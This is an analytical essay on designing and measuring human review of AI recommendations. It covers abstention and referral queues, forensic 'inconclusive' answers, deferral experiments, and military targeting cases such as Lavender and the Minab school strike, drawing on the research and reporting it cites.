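It is easy to add an "unsure" button or a legal power to disregard the AI's output. Whether reviewers can realistically use either depends on what happens to the case and to them afterwards.

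An option to abstain needs a default for what happens to the person while the case waits. In the example, the loss from referral is 5 only if the woman's payments continue. Suppose instead that the office suspends them on referral, and that this does 30 units of damage to an honest claimant. The expected loss from referral is then 5 + 30(1 − *p*), and the range in which referral is the best choice shrinks from 25–95% to about 70–93%. At 33%, the reviewer would do better to reject the recommendation than to refer the case. A safe default is therefore the one that does less harm if it turns out to be wrong, and it differs from case to case. For example, a hospital would treat a doubtful head scan as urgent, and the law of war counts people as civilians in case of doubt.

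Someone must also have time to take the referred cases. If a team reviews 400 recommendations a day and refers one in ten, 40 cases go to the specialist. At 20 minutes each, the specialist gets through 24 in an eight-hour day, so the queue grows by 16. After 20 working days it holds 320 cases, and a new referral waits more than 13 working days. Because a referral now delays a case much longer than it did in the first week, reviewers should be making fewer of them, though nobody may have told them. The organisation can hire a second specialist or narrow the grounds for referral. If it does neither, reviewers will learn that referred cases stall, and will probably stop referring them.

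Penalising referrals has the same effect as raising their cost. Suppose reviewers feel the costs in the example as their own, and a manager counts every referral as a failure to finish a case. If that adds 12 units to the reviewer's cost of referring, the total rises to 17 and the band disappears. A daily quota of completed cases has the same effect if referred cases don't count towards it. Some managers at the Polish job centres had a similar effect when they discouraged advisers from changing the category the algorithm had assigned.

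### "Inconclusive" in forensic science

Forensic examiners have long had the option to abstain. When they compare fingerprints, bullets or handwriting, they usually choose between "identification", "exclusion" and "inconclusive". Traces from crime scenes are often partial or smudged, and hardly anyone disputes that examiners sometimes need to answer "inconclusive". But examiners have argued for years about how to count those answers when a court asks for a method's error rate.

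*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) compares two imaginary methods, one that always gives the right answer and one that always returns "inconclusive". Both have an error rate of 0%, so the error rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) had 228 American firearms examiners make 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases, the metal shells ejected by a gun, to decide whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners gave 382 inconclusive answers and made six outright errors. The table applies four ways of counting to the published totals.

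| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Errors when the guns were different | Errors when the gun was the same |
|---|---|---|
| Left out altogether | 5 of 577 (0.9%) | 1 of 852 (0.1%) |
| In the total, but not as an error | 5 of 900 (0.6%) | 1 of 911 (0.1%) |
| Same as an elimination | 5 of 900 (0.6%) | 60 of 911 (6.6%) |
| Always an error | 328 of 900 (36.4%) | 60 of 911 (6.6%) |

So these examiners' error rate for different guns is either under 1% or over 36%, with no change in what they did.

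Each treatment has had defenders, or at least users. A panel of US presidential science advisers suggested leaving inconclusives out of error rate calculations. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, wanted to do the same for a study of handwriting examiners, which would have raised its false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. He complained that the study had in effect counted inconclusives as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted inconclusives as neither errors nor correct, and had also reported the rate he preferred.

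Dror and Scurich proposed using an expert panel or the consensus in a study to decide whether the evidence in each comparison was good enough for a firm answer. An examiner who said "inconclusive" when the evidence was good enough would then be marked wrong. Guyll and colleagues object that the panel can be wrong, and that an examiner who correctly identified the gun could be marked wrong because the panel had judged the evidence too weak.

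Swofford and colleagues want studies to publish how often examiners gave each of the three possible answers, separately for same-source and different-source comparisons, rather than reduce the answers to two error rates. They separate the question of whether an examiner followed the method when answering "inconclusive" from the question of how well the method tells the two kinds of comparison apart. The same approach seems right for AI review, where each recommendation is right or wrong and the reviewer can accept it, reject it or abstain.

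*Abstentions can be evidence for one answer.* In the cartridge study, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 35.9% of comparisons where the guns were different and 6.5% where the gun was the same. An inconclusive answer therefore multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 5.6, which in a criminal case would usually favour the defendant. In 201 of the 323 inconclusive answers about different guns, examiners noted that the marks disagreed, but not enough for an elimination. Guyll and colleagues suggest that some examiners refuse to eliminate a gun based on such marks, and some laboratories forbid it.

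This suggests that "inconclusive" is not a neutral answer, at least where one of the firm answers is harder to give than the other. A benefits office could create the same imbalance by requiring a supervisor's signature to clear someone but not to refer them. Honest people would then accumulate in the referral queue, so "referred" on a file would suggest innocence, though a reader might take it as a mild sign of guilt.

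*How to make better forensic decisions* objects to letting examiners abstain. An examiner who may say "inconclusive" uses two thresholds instead of one and gives no verdict on comparisons that fall between them, which are the hard ones. Tests therefore give little information about how well that examiner handles hard cases. This is a fair criticism of the testing, and testers could address it by asking for a best guess alongside each abstention. It is a much weaker argument for making people give verdicts they can't support in real cases.

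### Candidate lists and "none of these"

A face-recognition search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns the most similar faces. A system that always returns 20 faces will do so even if the person isn't in the database. The reviewer therefore needs three possible answers: "this one", "none of these" and "can't tell". Answering "none of these" means rejecting every candidate, which takes some confidence. If the photograph is too blurred to support either that answer or a match, the reviewer can abstain by answering "can't tell".

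If the interface only lets the reviewer pick a face, the reviewer will tend to pick the closest one. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the person they want is in the database in 400 of them. A reviewer who always picks the closest face will name the wrong person at least 600 times, however good the software is.

The same habit can produce excellent scores in a badly designed test. Guyll and colleagues criticise older firearms studies in which every cartridge case had a true match in the set, so examiners could succeed just by picking the closest one. A test of people who review candidate lists needs many lists that don't contain the right person.

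People don't necessarily use a "none of these" option well. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants could say that the person wasn't on the list, but they still made errors on more than half of the adult faces they had to find. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, which suggests that a "can't tell" from an ordinary officer is useful if it sends the case to an examiner. But a list can mislead even specialists, as one did in the Mayfield case.

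### When the system withholds its advice

Researchers have studied abstention by AI systems much more systematically. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a system to withhold an answer. The case may be ambiguous, for instance because the data lack a detail that would settle it, or it may be unlike anything in the system's training data. The difference probably matters to the person who receives the case, because an ambiguous case may well be hard for them too, while one that is unfamiliar to the system may be easy if they have seen something like it before.

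Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how to tell people that an AI has withheld its answer. They asked 198 online participants whether wildlife photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers used only photographs on which the AI was unsure enough to defer, and chose them so that its best guess was right exactly half the time. With each photograph, participants saw a note that the AI had deferred, its guess, both, or neither.

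Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with just the note. Showing the guess lowered their accuracy on average, and when a wrong guess appeared without the note, accuracy fell to 41.9%, which is below chance. Bondi and colleagues think the note may have made people concentrate harder, but they didn't measure how long anyone looked. They estimate that a system deferring on 1% of photographs would leave people about 1,000 to check each month instead of 109,000.

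Doctors reacted less well. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have none, one or more of three conditions that are treated differently: pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. The clinicians assessed three cases alone and then six with an AI. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the system had a prediction to withhold.

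| | Alone | Shown the prediction | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave an unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left out a necessary treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad advice eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the missed treatments. Clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition, yet many still seem to have read a withheld prediction as a negative one. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions shown for other conditions may have brought those conditions to mind more easily. The wildlife experiment had only one question per photograph, so when the AI withheld its guess, nothing else on the screen could draw attention away.

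The drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, and some of it could come from the order of the cases, because everyone did the unaided cases first and nobody did the later ones without AI. The rise in missed treatments was significant. It was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and 2 among those who had, but the researchers didn't test that difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians. Even with these caveats, a blank space beside two predictions needs a clearer label than "defers".

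#### Who listens to an AI that sometimes says nothing

Withholding advice can also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group saw "No advice available" instead of advice on two of the middle questions. The researchers then compared how often the groups took the AI's advice on the last two.

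The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 30% who rated their financial skills highest, people accepted the AI's advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy didn't predict how they would react. Among self-rated experts, occasionally withholding advice prevented a decline in acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, those who got advice every time took it less and less often, while those who sometimes went without it kept taking it.

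Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since the self-rated experts found the task less taxing when the AI sometimes gave no advice. But their own analysis attributes only about 2 of the 15 percentage points to this reduced effort. In cases where the other group got no advice, the AI recommended to the always-advised group a second option that was no better than the best one, and people may have tired of that advice in particular.

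All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could not hurt. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, self-rated experts who accept more advice will also accept more mistakes. The system also withheld advice at random, whereas a real one would withhold it in doubtful cases, making the remaining advice more accurate.

#### Systems that decide the rest alone

Some medical systems use deferral to divide the work instead of supporting a reviewer. One of them, CoDoC, uses a diagnostic AI's confidence scores to combine the AI's strengths with those of radiologists, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. That paper describes a similar system for grading liver scarring on CT scans, which reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92% in tests.

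Those percentages are the share of cases that no radiologist would look at. The system gives people more time for the scans it defers to them, but it removes human review from the rest, including any on which the AI is confidently wrong. Jabbour and colleagues point out that researchers tend to evaluate deferral by combining stored human answers with stored AI answers. This method assumes that people decide deferred cases as they would have without any AI, but the clinicians Jabbour and colleagues studied decided them differently.

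### Reviewers who can abstain themselves

The experiments on withheld advice don't show what reviewers do when they can abstain themselves, and the other studies discussed so far offer little more evidence. The closest thing to a test is the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, whose participants could either use the AI's answer or ask for more research. Those who saw no explanation asked for more research on 64.5% of the wrong answers and 27.2% of the right ones.

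If the AI were wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, people who behaved like this would send about 310 for research, including 65 that contained an error. That is nearly five referrals for each error caught, so the referrals are worthwhile only if an error costs at least nearly five times as much as a referral. But the participants didn't have to do the research or wait for it, and nobody was going to count their referrals, so they may have asked for it more freely than an employee would. The study also had no group without the option to abstain, so it can't show whether abstention improves decisions.

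### Does abstention let people avoid responsibility?

In the forensic dispute, Dror and Langenburg worried that "inconclusive" can be an "easy way out" for an examiner who has enough information to decide. The threshold calculation partly supports this worry. If reviewers are blamed for mistakes but lose nothing by referring cases, referral suits them across the whole range from 0% to 100%. The cartridge study also found that some examiners often answered "inconclusive" when the cartridges came from different guns, while others rarely or never did, which is hard to explain by the evidence alone.

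But removing the option to abstain doesn't make reviewers take responsibility. A nervous reviewer can accept the recommendation and blame the system later, and no one will notice unless the case goes wrong. Reviewers can also avoid deciding by choosing a middle answer, like the "medium" probability of guilt in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, which doesn't refer the case to anyone. A referral at least leaves a record and gets someone else to look at the case.

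An organisation can make evasion harder without punishing honest doubt. It could require reviewers to state on the referral form which way they lean and what would settle the matter, such as a home visit or a second scan. This takes only a sentence but is hard to do without having read the file. The form should also go to a named person who must then decide, because nobody is responsible for a case that can keep being passed on.

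Managers can compare how often reviewers with similar caseloads refer cases, provided they treat the figure as a reason to ask questions and not as a target. A reviewer who refers three times as often as everyone else may be avoiding decisions, or may be the only one who has noticed that the system keeps confusing people with the same name.

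## Military targeting as a test of the whole design

Under the law of armed conflict, the default for an officer who is unsure about a proposed target is not to attack, whereas an unsure reviewer in a benefits office has to weigh the burden of a referral against the harm of a mistake. But the officer may have very little time, and nobody can reverse a wrong approval on appeal.

### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

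The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian building for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 52 gives a school as one example of such a building.

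Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the treaty. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify likely to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they are parties. States have disputed the presumption of civilian status more. The Pentagon's law of war manual rejected it in 2015, but since 2023 it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Britain interprets the rule on persons as applying only when there is substantial doubt. The treaty doesn't define doubt as a percentage, so an officer who estimates an 85% chance that a target is military can't look up whether that is enough to permit an attack.

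In deciding whether a precaution is "feasible", a military may consider burdens such as delay, extra staff or danger to its own troops. Wolf interprets the term as requiring a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden. Suppose that a slower method of selecting targets would halve the number of wrong nominations. If 20 in every 100 nominations are wrong under the faster method, the slower one spares ten people or buildings per 100 nominations, and the law probably requires it. If only one in 100 is wrong, the slower method spares one person or building per 200 nominations, and a military could more easily argue that the delay outweighs the benefit.

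The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that AI should support human decisions about the use of force, not replace them. Wolf draws practical measures from a 2024 report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, which recommends that militaries choose operators carefully, train them to recognise targets that a biased system is likely to propose, and give them suitable working hours and enough time to review each target. These recommendations concern the reviewer, as does most legal writing on the subject. Wolf's own contribution is to look for precautions that militaries can take before a nomination reaches the reviewer.

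### A nomination from data to decision

Wolf divides the targeting process into stages. Lawyers and commanders decide which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets. Someone chooses a method for sorting people or objects into targets and non-targets, and the features to sort them by. The system proposes a target, a person confirms or rejects it, and someone then has to find the target and make sure it is the right one. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because carelessness at one stage wastes the care taken at another. NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners, who were not using AI, had mistaken it for a different building. American databases did not show that the embassy had moved.

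Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, and an AI system nominates it as a target based on that entry. The table shows where each of the five features of review could apply, and how each could be missing.

| Feature | If present | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | The reviewer can open the images and reports behind the entry and see their dates | The screen shows "barracks" and a location |
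| Independent judgement | A second analyst says what the building is from recent images, before seeing the entry | Everyone starts from the word "barracks" |
| Contrary indicators and rival explanations | The nomination lists signs of civilian use and other things the building could now be | The system collects only what supports the entry |
| Time | Somebody can take a fresh look before the list closes | Nominations arrive faster than anyone can check them |
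| Abstention | A doubtful building stays off the list until somebody has verified it | A doubtful building stays on the list unless somebody objects |

The legal presumption corresponds to the last row, but it depends on the others. A reviewer who sees only "barracks" has no reason to doubt it and will approve the strike in good faith. The presumption therefore protects civilians only if the contrary evidence reaches someone who can act on it.

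Nominations of people often rest on what Wolf calls proxy features. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is a reliable sign of that. If members of an armed group don't wear uniforms, a system has to identify them by several weak signs. In Wolf's illustration, 99% of the people who show every sign belong to the group, but only half of its members show them all. If the group has 1,000 members, a system that requires every sign will find 500 of them and wrongly flag about five civilians. Requiring fewer signs finds more members but also flags more civilians. Whoever decides how many signs to require has therefore made a decision about verification before any reviewer sees a name.

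Wolf sees two ways for the reviewer to catch mistakes. The first is a plausibility test. Nobody is likely to retrace a calculation with hundreds of inputs during a military operation, but the reviewer can look at some of the underlying data and ask whether the proposal makes sense. The second is to check a feature that the system has not used, which gives the reviewer some independent information.

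### Lavender

The best-known account of such a review is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. It describes Lavender, a system said to have rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the report, Lavender marked about 37,000 people, and the military accepted its nominations knowing that roughly one in ten was wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Officers were reportedly required to check only that the target was male, because neither group was known to have female operatives.

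At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check does provide a contrary indicator, because a woman's name would be strong evidence of a mistake. But it cannot catch a man wrongly flagged, which is presumably the more common error. None of the other features appears in this account, since the officer saw the machine's answer first and had no reason to open the data behind it.

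The Israeli military denied the report. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that its databases are tools for analysts, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. According to Responsible Statecraft, the military also complained that the magazine exaggerated the role of these tools. A related system called Gospel proposes locations to strike. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes the military's stated goal for it as a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's. That would be a strong safeguard if the analysts reached their recommendations without seeing Gospel's, but it is unclear from this phrase whether they do.

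Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. This would shift responsibility from hurried officers to the people who set the threshold, but it would not show that the reviews were good. The two sides' accounts are also partly compatible, because a military can require an independent examination that some of its officers skip. Wolf treats the report's accuracy as uncertain and uses it only as an illustration, which seems right while outsiders have no records of the reviews.

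### Maven and the school at Minab

The evidence on the American strike at Minab is better, though most of it comes from anonymous officials. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the city's Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault and that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation.

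The American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from more than 150 sources to help staff plan operations and choose targets. Kahn and colleagues report that when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven earlier, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in Iran, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Press reports have named Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, as part of the system, but no official finding has been made public on what Claude contributed or whether it handled the Minab school's record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says people keep the final authority over what to attack and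 when. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school.

The fullest account of the inquiry comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays that account, the school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. Walls separated it from the base by about 2017, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed bright paint and a football field. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

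The New York Times had found that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. That does not fit well with the commercial images from 2018, and the Pentagon's unpublished report may explain the discrepancy. Either way, evidence that the target was a school existed years before the strike, and the people who approved the target apparently never saw it.

#### Warnings that people passed over

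Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to the same CNN report, as relayed in Reed's *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (2026), the officials added the targets to a strike list shortly before the war began.

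Bloomberg's sources describe almost the opposite failure, in which some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Both accounts could be true if the platform with the alerts was separate from Maven, or if different people made different mistakes. But the remedies would differ. Staff who wrongly assume that a system checks its data need to know that it doesn't, or need one that does, while officials who dismiss a warning need a procedure that stops them from dismissing it with a click.

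The alerts may also have been too common to be useful. An alert based on age alone would have appeared on every old record, including those of real bases. The analyst's 2019 note would have singled out the school because it concerned that specific building.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault also left less time to finalise targets. They also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but planners prepare target lists in advance, so that figure does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target.

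Palantir told Bloomberg that checking the intelligence fed into Maven is not its job, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. One of Bloomberg's sources said the company has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag facts that would disqualify it.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. Its report is not binding. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Central Command's chief as saying in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry was "coming to an end", but by mid-October the Pentagon had not published it. The Straits Times reports that senior officials intend to withhold it until after the November elections at the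 earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would compel its release.

### Two experiments with military reviewers

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested whether officers approve whatever a machine proposes, as critics of military AI often assume. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes using information from either the AI system or human intelligence officers.

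Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from officers than when it came from an AI. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to harm many civilians, and giving participants more detailed information closed it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. According to their abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, explanations led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

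The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a machine more than a colleague. It is much weaker evidence that they check proposals from either, because someone could approve most AI nominations without checking and still approve slightly more from human officers. The reported measure is also willingness to approve strikes, not the ability to tell sound strikes from bad ones. If explanations make people as willing to accept an AI's nomination as a human's, they help when the nomination is right and do harm when it is wrong. In the innovation contest described earlier, written rationales led evaluators to make more mistakes by following an AI. Shereshevsky himself describes the experiment as a single study with clear limitations.

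#### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues did vary whether the advice was right. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds per picture. After answering, they usually received a suggestion from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, from an earlier survey in nine countries.

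On the easier pictures, cadets changed a right answer to match wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 cases, or 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public in cases where the AI was wrong. These estimates do not count people whose wrong first answer the AI confirmed.

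Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was far more common than excessive trust. That conclusion looks unreliable. They say that the 516 cases they counted were only those in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy pictures each, and AI advice on four in nine of them, would produce about 524 cases in total, so the 516 must be nearly all of them. Roughly half involved correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of those as rejections. Most of these probably came from cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

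This problem does not affect the finding that cadets were misled less often, but the reason for that finding is unclear. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, about what they would get by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A difference in how often the two groups were misled remains after adjusting for practice scores. But the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the researchers accept that they can't prove military training made the difference.

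Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting tested systems more would be sensible with real systems, but here the researchers assigned the label independently of whether the advice was right, so it could not help cadets tell good advice from bad.

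#### Wartime tempo

Seven seconds is fast, but the whole West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show how a reviewer performs late in a long shift, after hundreds of sound nominations. The survey's advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a military would expect its own system to be consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate. The cadets also gave their own answer first, while an officer reviewing a list of nominations starts from the machine's answer.

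Survey participants also face none of the pressure from superiors that Bloomberg's sources describe, and they know that researchers are watching them. The Australian Army Research Centre has tried to get closer to real conditions by putting people in simulations and recording what they did. Its researchers found that people working with an AI system may ignore its data entirely. This agrees with the Israeli result. Experiments now offer little support for the critics' view that reviewers rubber-stamp everything, although review at wartime speed remains largely untested.

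Neither the Israeli nor the West Point experiment reproduced the failure reported at Minab, where the mistake was in the record that everyone relied on. A careful cadet could catch wrong advice by studying the aircraft pictures, at least in the easier rounds, but an officer who checked the main database would have found the school listed as a military facility.

### Competing hypotheses or existing doctrine

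One response is to require targeting systems to search for evidence against each nomination and show the reviewer what else the target might be, even if this slows operations. Part of the argument for this comes from CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, which warns that human judgement risks becoming a formality when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, or when a military comes to associate success with the speed and scale of its targeting.

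The rule on doubt also depends on reviewers seeing the contrary evidence. If a system hides it, they may have no reason to give a building the benefit of the doubt, and the rule fails without anyone knowingly breaking it. If Palantir could, within months of the strike, build a tool to look for disqualifying facts, and the tool works, then on Wolf's reading of "feasible" commanders will find it harder to argue that such a search is impracticable.

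Taking a fresh look at a fixed building need not cause a long delay. If each look takes 20 minutes, 1,000 targets need about 333 hours of work, or 42 analysts for one eight-hour shift. That is a small number compared with the 2,000 people whose work a team of 20 can reportedly now do. A delay would be harder to justify for a rocket launcher about to fire, because it could get people on the attacker's side killed. A duty to show competing hypotheses would have to allow for that difference, as the feasibility test already does.

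Others argue that existing doctrine is enough. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, points out that in the Israeli military only a commander can make the final decision to use force, whatever tools the staff have used. AFCEA, a military technology association, quotes the lawyer Tal Mimran, who describes Gospel as a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. On this view, analysts, lawyers and commanders check a target in turn, as they did before AI, and the law already requires them to verify it and to hold back when in doubt. Training may also help, and the cadets' results are compatible with that.

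This side can also cite Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the platform had already prompted officials to look again, and they went ahead anyway. Commanders who bypass an alert may also skip a list of rival hypotheses. Such a list might also have missed the school if the system drew only on the main database. Rejecting good advice can also cause harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

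But Minab is strong evidence against the claim that layered review is sufficient. Analysts, lawyers and commanders who all read the same wrong entry will tend to make the same mistake, however many of them sign off. Giving an officer the authority to disregard a recommendation doesn't help if the officer has no reason to doubt it.

A rule to address the reported failures would have two parts. The system would have to search other databases for notes about the same site, which could have turned up the analyst's 2019 observations. It would also have to remove any target with an expired record from the strike list until a named person had looked at current images, with any exception for urgent cases recorded and signed. This would be somewhat slower, but the software would apply the legal presumption by default, without relying on an officer to notice a warning. Nobody has published a test of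 such a rule, and staff under pressure might renew old records in bulk.

Shereshevsky is more worried about strikes that pass every check. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back simply because they could not find or process more targets. A human team might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. He and Yuval Shany suggest presuming AI-assisted strikes illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing them only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that high-value targets are hard to define and that such limits could encourage the defending side to hide its forces among civilians. Better review would not address this problem, because a reviewer could be right to approve all 50 targets.

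## Measuring whether review is effective

Review is effective if the final decisions contain fewer or less harmful mistakes than the same system would produce without it. An army, hospital or benefits office can have a person approve every recommendation, meet every legal requirement and know exactly who is accountable without making better decisions. Its reviewers can even add more errors than they remove.

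Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding form they describe is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder. Synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone, is the hardest.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the system has a stop button and whether anyone has told the reviewer about automation bias. An empirical test measures how many wrong outputs reviewers notice and correct over a set period. Empirical tests need specialist staff, and their results may not apply to another office and can go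 out of date when the model or the reviewers change.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with tests, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. That seems to rely too much on the checklist, because an office can clearly satisfy every item on it while its reviewers miss most errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, goes further and argues that the law should require tests.

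### AI alone, human alone and the pair

A test of review needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of these tasks.

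| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI improved people's results in both tasks, but people improved on the AI's results only with the birds. With the hotel reviews, they made its results four percentage points worse. A manager should compare the joint results of the human and AI with those of the human alone when deciding whether to buy the AI, and with those of the AI alone when deciding whether to keep the reviewer.

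Many studies only compare reviewers who have AI assistance with reviewers who don't. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases in which a judgment may be entered because the defendant did not respond. Those with an AI assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without. They improved at both accepting and rejecting correctly, so the assistant did not just make them stricter. This is good evidence that the assistant helps reviewers, but it doesn't show how much the reviewers add to the assistant.

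### What experiments on pairs have found

Vaccaro and colleagues' paper is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect size in the table, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the pair did worse.

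| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, tasks that create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

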